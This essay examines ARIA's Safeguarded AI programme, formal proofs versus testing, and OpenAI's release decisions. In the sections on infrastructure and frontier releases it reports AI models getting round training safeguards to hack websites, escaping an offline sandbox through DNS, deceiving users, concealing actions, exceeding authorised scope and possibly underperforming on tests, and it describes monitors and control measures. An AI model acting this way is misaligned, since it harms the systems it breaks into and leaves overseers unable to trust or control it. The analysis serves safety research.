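
### What ARIA changed

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, explains why the agency dropped the second phase of the machine-learning area. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, which it expected to work from the beginning of 2026 until the end of 2027. In the first phase, up to five teams were to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

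Dalrymple said he had come to think he would probably choose none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and they did so shortly before applications closed.

ARIA put the £18 million into tooling and widened that area's scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. It did not yet commit to cybersecurity. In the interview, Dalrymple called a formally verified firewall only his "leading hypothesis" for a demonstration.

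According to its programme page, ARIA later decided not to go ahead with the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or processes. Teams from the first phase can finish their projects, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run it since before it began, took over as director.

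In May 2026, Ammann published version 2.0 of the thesis, which starts with cybersecurity but keeps energy, supply chains and clinical trials as possible applications. The target is uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The financial ambition has hardly changed, since £300 million a year indefinitely is worth £6 billion today at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

The stated purpose has changed more. It was mainly to make AI safe, and now it is also to use AI as the main tool for making other things safe. In April 2025, ARIA's website said that the programme aimed "to develop the safety standards we need for transformational AI". By June 2026, the aim was to use fleets of AI agents to verify critical systems and so make society more resilient.

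### Results so far

According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams joined the applications area, and Oxford researchers led two major projects in the programme.

ARIA's programme page gives the most detail about SAILS, a team that works on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its leaders run a start-up called HASH. They interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. They are now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA does not report a proof about a working controller or a system in everyday use.

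The page gives no comparable results for energy or transport. That is weak evidence of failure, because ARIA had asked the first-phase teams only to lay the groundwork, and it then cancelled the next phase. The claim that companies in these fields would adopt AI with proven safety limits is still untested.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects in the tooling area. Together they are meant to produce a common mathematical language, with a definition about as long as a dissertation, for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. This is the most abstract part of the programme and the closest to the 2024 framework.

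ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles. The teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and the teams use the last week to review the results and choose the next target.

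This schedule is demanding. The call expects most teams to have two to four people. In a six-week cycle, four people provide about 0.46 person-years of labour, whereas the seL4 kernel took 22.7. To verify something as large as seL4 in one cycle, a team of four would need to be about 50 times as productive as seL4's developers. Teams can choose smaller targets, but their progress from cycle to cycle should still show how much AI helps much better than a benchmark of short programs does. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

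### Two explanations for the change

ARIA says it dropped the machine-learning area because frontier AI would soon supply what that area was meant to build. A critic could reply that the general aim had proved out of reach and that ARIA retreated to software because proofs already worked there. This reading fits Dickson's fourth limitation, that AI would help with proofs long before it could do the modelling and specification.

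If ARIA is right, engineers should soon be able to use ordinary frontier models to describe a power grid and train a controller that they can prove safe. Someone should then reach the cancelled area's target without its £18 million, and ARIA should have good reason to return to physical applications. If the critics are right, verified software will improve quickly while verified control of physical systems keeps being delayed, because describing the world is the hard part.

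ARIA's account of the machine-learning area is plausible. The agency stopped before any team had begun the main work, so it had no failed experiment to cover up. But Dalrymple supported his view of AI progress with a chart of AI performance on software research and development, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. The chart is good evidence that AI will get better at writing and verifying code, but weaker evidence that it will produce a sound model of a power grid.

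The same explanation is less convincing for the applications area. If AI will soon make world models easy to build, demonstrations in energy and medicine should be getting easier, so dropping them seems odd. Dalrymple said he also chose software because he had come to expect AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed quicker results, and because feedback comes much faster in information technology. These are sensible reasons to start with software, but they imply that the physical demonstrations would have taken too long.

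ARIA gives another reason, which has little to do with mathematics. The applications area was meant to demonstrate an alternative to the general-purpose chat interface that would let people benefit from a dangerous model with much less risk. This would have been most valuable if developers kept such models off the open market. ARIA now says that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use means useful for both good and harmful purposes). Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, which is why the programme now concentrates on resilience.

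ARIA has therefore largely given up on its aim of a near-term agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The critics are right about that outcome, but the agency attributes it to the speed of AI development and the state of international politics. It doesn't report that any team tried to build a sound world model and failed. The critics' technical explanation may still be correct, but the programme has not tested it.

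Ammann herself describes the remaining work much as they do. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications, Ammann (2026) says that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Her thesis leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. A successful call for work on energy or medical devices would be some evidence for ARIA's explanation, but the programme is due to finish at the end of that year.

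The new plan does have a clear advantage over the old one, because a verified firewall protects its owner even if nobody else installs one. Dalrymple's equilibrium depended on rival developers and governments accepting the same restrictions.

### Whether narrow applications add up

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that narrow applications could add up to something general, because the workflow that produces them is general and engineers can reuse a world model or a specification for the next AI system, which spreads the cost. If that is right, the charge that advocates claim more when they discuss importance than when they discuss feasibility would lose much of its force.

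The argument is strongest for software, because the same components run almost everywhere. A proof about a piece of Android code covers every phone that runs that code under the conditions the proof assumes. Physical systems vary more. A model of one town's grid may be a good starting point for the next town, but engineers still have to find out where the two grids differ.

The protection the applications add also depends on how an attack works. Suppose verified software reduces an attacker's chance of success at each of four independent points from near certainty to 50 per cent. If the attacker has to get past all four, the overall chance of success falls to about 6 per cent. If getting past any one is enough, an attacker who tries all four still has about a 94 per cent chance. Partial coverage is therefore much more valuable where an attack has to pass through several secured systems than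 where the attacker can choose among them.

ARIA's call is about "pure cyber" attacks, which consist of sending bits through wires. It leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or use physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of all cyberattacks. Even complete success would leave the other 60 to 70 per cent, which would probably grow as attackers who could no longer break the code tried to trick staff instead.

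ARIA acknowledges that these other routes need their own defences, and argues that defenders could concentrate on them once the code was secure. That seems reasonable, but it means the claim that defenders can win outright applies only to the part of the problem ARIA has selected. Even within that part, ARIA admits in the call that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions about the underlying system may fail, which is why it pays for a red team.

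Applications can also affect one another. Dalrymple points out in the first thesis that a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, and that a vaccine project changes the epidemic. A proof about the grid that assumes normal demand may therefore stop applying because of a decision in another domain, even if both systems meet their specifications. Twenty domains have 190 pairs that might interact in this way, not counting larger combinations. Dalrymple wanted a common modelling language partly so that engineers could connect such models. In the physical world, then, Ammann's argument about adding up relies on this language, which ARIA is still developing.

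### Whether secure infrastructure counts as AI safety

Ammann expects guaranteed safe AI to first become strategically important by securing critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage a rogue AI or hostile person could do. She has in mind verified hardware, rewritten software without exploitable bugs, and better protection for power, water and transport. Hatfield-Dodds thought AI might finally make better software security affordable, but objected that this is at most part of an AI safety agenda.

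The objection has some merit because securing software does not change the AI. Verifying a hospital's servers makes the hospital harder to attack, but it does not make the AI less likely to attempt an attack.

The reply about stolen models concerns the AI more directly. A laboratory might hope to use a fairly well-aligned AI to slow a dangerous race towards superintelligence, but a thief could use a copy to speed it up, however well the laboratory had aligned the original. Another participant said the point holds even for people who don't think superintelligence would kill everyone, and that better security also helps AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely without trusting it.

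A recent incident supports the argument about control. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that a rogue OpenAI model got round safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A verified sandbox or a more secure website might have prevented the attack. When the attacker is an AI still in training, securing the computers around it is clearly part of AI safety.

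The same article says governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns make ARIA's case for urgency look strong. A proof that takes six weeks would have come too late for those websites, but verified software already in place could have kept some of them online.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection still works against anyone who wants security to replace research on the AI itself, but ARIA does not want that. In version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann asks whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030, because the programme's benefits depend partly on the models' reliability. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists ARIA among the backers of the Alignment Project, a separate £27 million effort that supports about 60 research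 projects on making advanced AI act as intended.

The programme could even increase the danger a little. Dalrymple wants to publish its tools so that AI companies can train their next models on them. He points out that a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests. This training should improve the proofs, but better mathematical reasoning is a general capability that a model could use for other things.

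### Dangers that secure domains would leave

If the programme succeeded completely, and every bank, hospital, power grid and AI laboratory ran on software that did exactly what its specification said, an AI would struggle to do harm by breaking into computers. The software would do much less to constrain an AI that had permission to use those computers.

Dalrymple wants the verified firewall to protect connections that used to run on dedicated wires and now often use the internet, such as those between power stations and control rooms. The firewall would block a forged command to cut off a hospital's power. If the grid's own AI controller sent the same command, the firewall would let it through, because the controller has permission to send it. Preventing that harm requires a proof about the controller's decisions, based on a world model and a specification that mentions hospitals. As companies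 delegate more decisions to AI, more harmful commands could come from authorised systems.

Manipulation would also remain possible, because an AI could persuade an accountant to approve a payment without exploiting a fault in the bank's software. Ammann had already conceded that her approach is a poor fit for chatbots.

Security in the chosen domains also wouldn't restrain a model that anyone can download. Verified servers can protect weights from theft, but they can't recall weights that a developer has published, and the person running the model doesn't have to install a gatekeeper. Such a model might help someone grow a pathogen without attacking any computer. A verified DNA synthesizer would close one route if its list of forbidden sequences were good enough. The British government is approaching this problem separately, with plans for a £100 million laboratory that would use AI to detect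 and track biological threats.

Securing infrastructure is even less effective against AI that helps develop its successors, because that AI works on the laboratory's computers with permission. If it subtly trained the next model to pursue the wrong goals, verified servers would run that training correctly. A proof could limit which files the AI changes or how much computing power it uses, but nobody has a formal specification for a successor with acceptable goals.

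Finally, people could lose control without any attack. Ammann herself asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through which people keep them working in the public interest. A government that relied on AI for most of its planning might gradually stop listening to the people affected, even if every program met its specification. Proofs could make this more likely, since one of the programme's aims is to let AI work in areas where a person must now supervise each step. ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications and verification can reflect social values and remain under effective governance, which is a largely institutional question that a proof checker can't settle.

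## The release of a frontier model

Developers release general-purpose AI models without proof of safety. They test a model, add safeguards, and weigh the results before deciding whether to release it. Provable safety would have to replace or improve this practice, so it makes sense to compare the two.

### Perfection or current practice

Dickson asked whether anyone could prove that the worst outcomes will not happen, and concluded that nobody can. Every safety method fails by that standard, including the tests that developers now rely on. Dalrymple and colleagues instead compare their approach with testing. They think developers should have to make a positive, quantified case for safety rather than just report that testers found nothing wrong. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of civil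 engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Advocates who claim that proof is the only path to safe AI would have to show that no improvement in testing and monitoring could be enough, while those who claim that proof is worth funding need only show that it adds something to those methods at a reasonable cost. Nobody has offered a proof that a whole general-purpose model is fit for release, so proof has to be compared with testing and monitoring on particular properties, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet.

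### How developers decide now

OpenAI starts with capability tests, which measure how much harm a model could do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI acted as if the capability might be present, which is cautious in the same way as a sound overapproximation. But a model could deliberately underperform on these tests, and the framework lists this among the risks for which OpenAI was still developing tests.

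Alignment tests measure whether a model does what people intend, such as staying within its instructions and reporting honestly on its work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor a model while it works by inspecting its internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use.

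According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

A safety case combines such evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A gatekeeper with a proof would be a control measure.

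In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be hard. Its guidelines don't cover release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise that they are in a test, attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and store records that nobody can alter.

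In November, OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations to check parts of its work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
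- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to investigate, but "subversion" has no formal definition, so there is nothing yet for a verifier to check.

### A model held back and a break-in

Existing methods can stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product because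 of the test results.

In July, however, OpenAI's safeguards had failed to stop agents under test from breaking into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This is a sensible way to learn as long as the first failure of each kind does little damage.

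Two tests of the same model can also support opposite conclusions. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cybersecurity tasks, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute noted that the models' awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced the results. Both sets of tests may be accurate, since a model can stay within its authorised scope in an office task and exceed it in a hacking exercise, so the verdict depends heavily on which situations the testers choose.

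### Whether a proof could have covered these failures

Engineers could formalise part of GPT-6.1 Astra's problem with scope. A gatekeeper could restrict the agent to tools the user has approved, and engineers could prove that it blocks every other request. The proof would hold however badly the network behaved, but the gatekeeper would not stop the agent from using an approved tool for an unapproved purpose. If a user lets the agent delete files and asks it to clear out the ones nobody needs, the gatekeeper can't distinguish an unwanted draft from an important one.

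A program can also check only some aspects of honesty. If an agent reports running 40 tests and an unalterable log records only 12, a simple program can detect the lie, but it can't verify a claim that the agent "reviewed the results carefully". In any case, OpenAI wanted to know whether the new model behaved worse than the old one, and answering that required experiments.

Advocates have a better case with the July failure. Whether a sandbox can reach the outside world is a fairly narrow question about infrastructure, and Amazon already offers tools that use automated reasoning to check which parts of a customer's cloud network can reach each other. But the proof would need a model of every channel out of the sandbox. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. It exploited a weakness in the handling of DNS, the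 system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Engineers who left DNS out of their network model could have proved the sandbox isolated and still had this escape.

A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its newer monitors, which raised an alert long before the point of the break-in. This is encouraging, although OpenAI built those monitors knowing what had happened in July.

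Proofs of isolation are most useful before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains broader access. A released agent may need email, files and websites to be useful, which rules out a proof that it can't reach them. A gatekeeper would have to judge how the agent uses them, and acceptable use is much harder to specify than isolation.

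### What a clean test record proves

Testing can also put an upper bound on a model's rate of serious failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent tests without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

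Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They write that its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. The "probably" is needed because a car that fails once every million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

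Tests find common failures easily. A model that misbehaves in 29.2 per cent of runs has only about a 3 per cent chance of getting through ten independent runs cleanly. Rare failures are harder to find, and many similar tests can give false confidence. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios with 100 variations each, and the variations of a scenario always pass or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent tests. If they all pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

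The bound also assumes that use will resemble testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A deceptive model might behave well only when it detects a test. Attackers are an even bigger problem, because they choose their inputs. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model do something dangerous. The developer's 3,000 random tests have a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a prompt, while an attacker who sends a million random prompts has a 63 per cent chance of finding one. An attacker who searches intelligently will need far fewer. The developer's limit of 0.1 per cent would still be correct for random prompts, but it doesn't apply to prompts an attacker chooses.

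### Adding the assumptions to the bound

A proof has a similar weakness. As with the car that might meet ice, the chance that an assumption is false adds to the proved risk. If ε is the proved limit and δ the probability that the world model or safety specification is wrong, then:

*total risk ≤ ε + δ*

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.050001, almost all of it from the assumptions.

At first sight, 3,000 clean tests seem better than this proof, since 0.1 per cent is far below 5 per cent. But the test result needs its own δ, the probability that use will not resemble testing, and an attacker can push this close to 1. The two risks also grow differently over time. A false assumption about how data can leave a sandbox may be false on every task, but if it is true, it stays true. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent applies again to each new task. The table gives the highest chance of at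 least one serious failure that each kind of evidence allows:

| Evidence | One task | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with ε = 10⁻⁶ per task, and a 5% chance that an assumption is false throughout | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| A limit of 0.1% per task from clean tests, if use resembles testing | 0.1% | 63% |

The proof is better over many tasks even though its assumptions are fairly doubtful. This is an argument for proof where a single failure could be catastrophic. However, the 5 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to measure δ for a frontier model. If the true figure were 70 per cent, the tests would look better even at 1,000 tasks. An attacker will also look for the false assumption, so even if engineers estimate δ well from accidents, their estimate may be too low.

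Combining safeguards does not remove this uncertainty. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000. But if a shared weakness disables both once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together at least that often. An AI capable enough to escape the sandbox may well be better than average at deceiving the monitor.

### Where to put the effort

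Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that her approach at least states its assumptions. The formula supports this point, because testers also have a δ and often do not write it down. But stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true, and a safety case can state its assumptions without containing a proof.

Ammann also compared her approach with the laboratories' plans in early 2025. She understood that they mostly hoped to have a better idea of what to do by the time dangerous capabilities arrived, and that some promised to pause if they did not. That comparison is now partly out of date. After the July failure, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when, according to OpenAI, new safety and security requirements were in place.

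Her argument about coordination has become more relevant. Rivals could check a proof without trusting each other, and a "zero-knowledge" proof would also keep confidential data hidden. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits, with each developer showing that it has adequate safeguards before its models cross one. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A cryptographic proof that a stated program produced a score from stated weights and text would solve this problem, if such proofs became practical to compute for large models. The proof would not show that perplexity measures danger well, and OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges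 that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Omohundro's case for proof depends on attackers. He accepts that tests can give real probabilities when use resembles testing, but he expects powerful AI to exploit whatever nobody has proved secure, a point he repeats in the comments under *Provably Safe AI*. The July failure fits that prediction and strengthens the case for proving properties of sandboxes and login systems. It gives less support for using proof in a decision like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI had no formal statement of honesty to prove.

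Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modelling, the direct search for what could go wrong that he recommended in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He agrees that developers need high assurance before they build or release AI that could cause a catastrophe, but he expects to achieve it by extending current techniques, including formal verification. OpenAI's move towards safety cases is close to what he wanted, since a good safety case is largely a threat model with supporting evidence. But a threat model can leave something out just as a specification can, and OpenAI's tests had missed the failures of its long-running model.

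The two sides could probably accept the same safety case for some models. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a positive safety case to use experiments, theory or both, so it could combine a proof that a sandbox is isolated with tests of the model's honesty. The two sides would still disagree about the most dangerous models. Dalrymple and colleagues expect those to need guarantees based on a world model, whereas Hatfield-Dodds would accept "whatever actually works in practice". If the necessary proof does not exist, Dalrymple and colleagues' position implies delaying the release, while Hatfield-Dodds's position allows a decision based on other evidence.

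### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for a method between proof and testing. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formalising *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by presuming that its parts are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two of its internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in 1,000. From these rates alone, a proof can only show that the danger occurs on at most one input in 1,000, because the features might always occur together. A heuristic argument multiplies the rates and gives an estimate of one in a million. Confirming that estimate by random testing would take about three million runs without the dangerous behavior. If a researcher then finds that the second feature is active on half of the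 inputs that activate the first, the estimate rises to one in 2,000.

Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be reasonable and still give the wrong answer. It avoids the worst-case reasoning that makes interval bounds on large networks loose, but it could badly underestimate the risk if a saboteur had deliberately linked the two features, or if training had linked them without anyone noticing.

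The results so far are modest. In a 2025 conference paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models produce particular rare outputs. Extrapolating from the network's internal activity gave more accurate estimates than random testing. However, testing that concentrates on inputs likely to produce the output, and then corrects for that selection, was more accurate still.

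In 2025, the Center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random testing does with the same computing power. Its researchers have reported success with wide networks whose weights are random, but trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the estimate has to account for. In January 2026, the Center released a collection of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo and invited others to match random testing on one of them, a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The largest language models have more than a billion times as many parameters.
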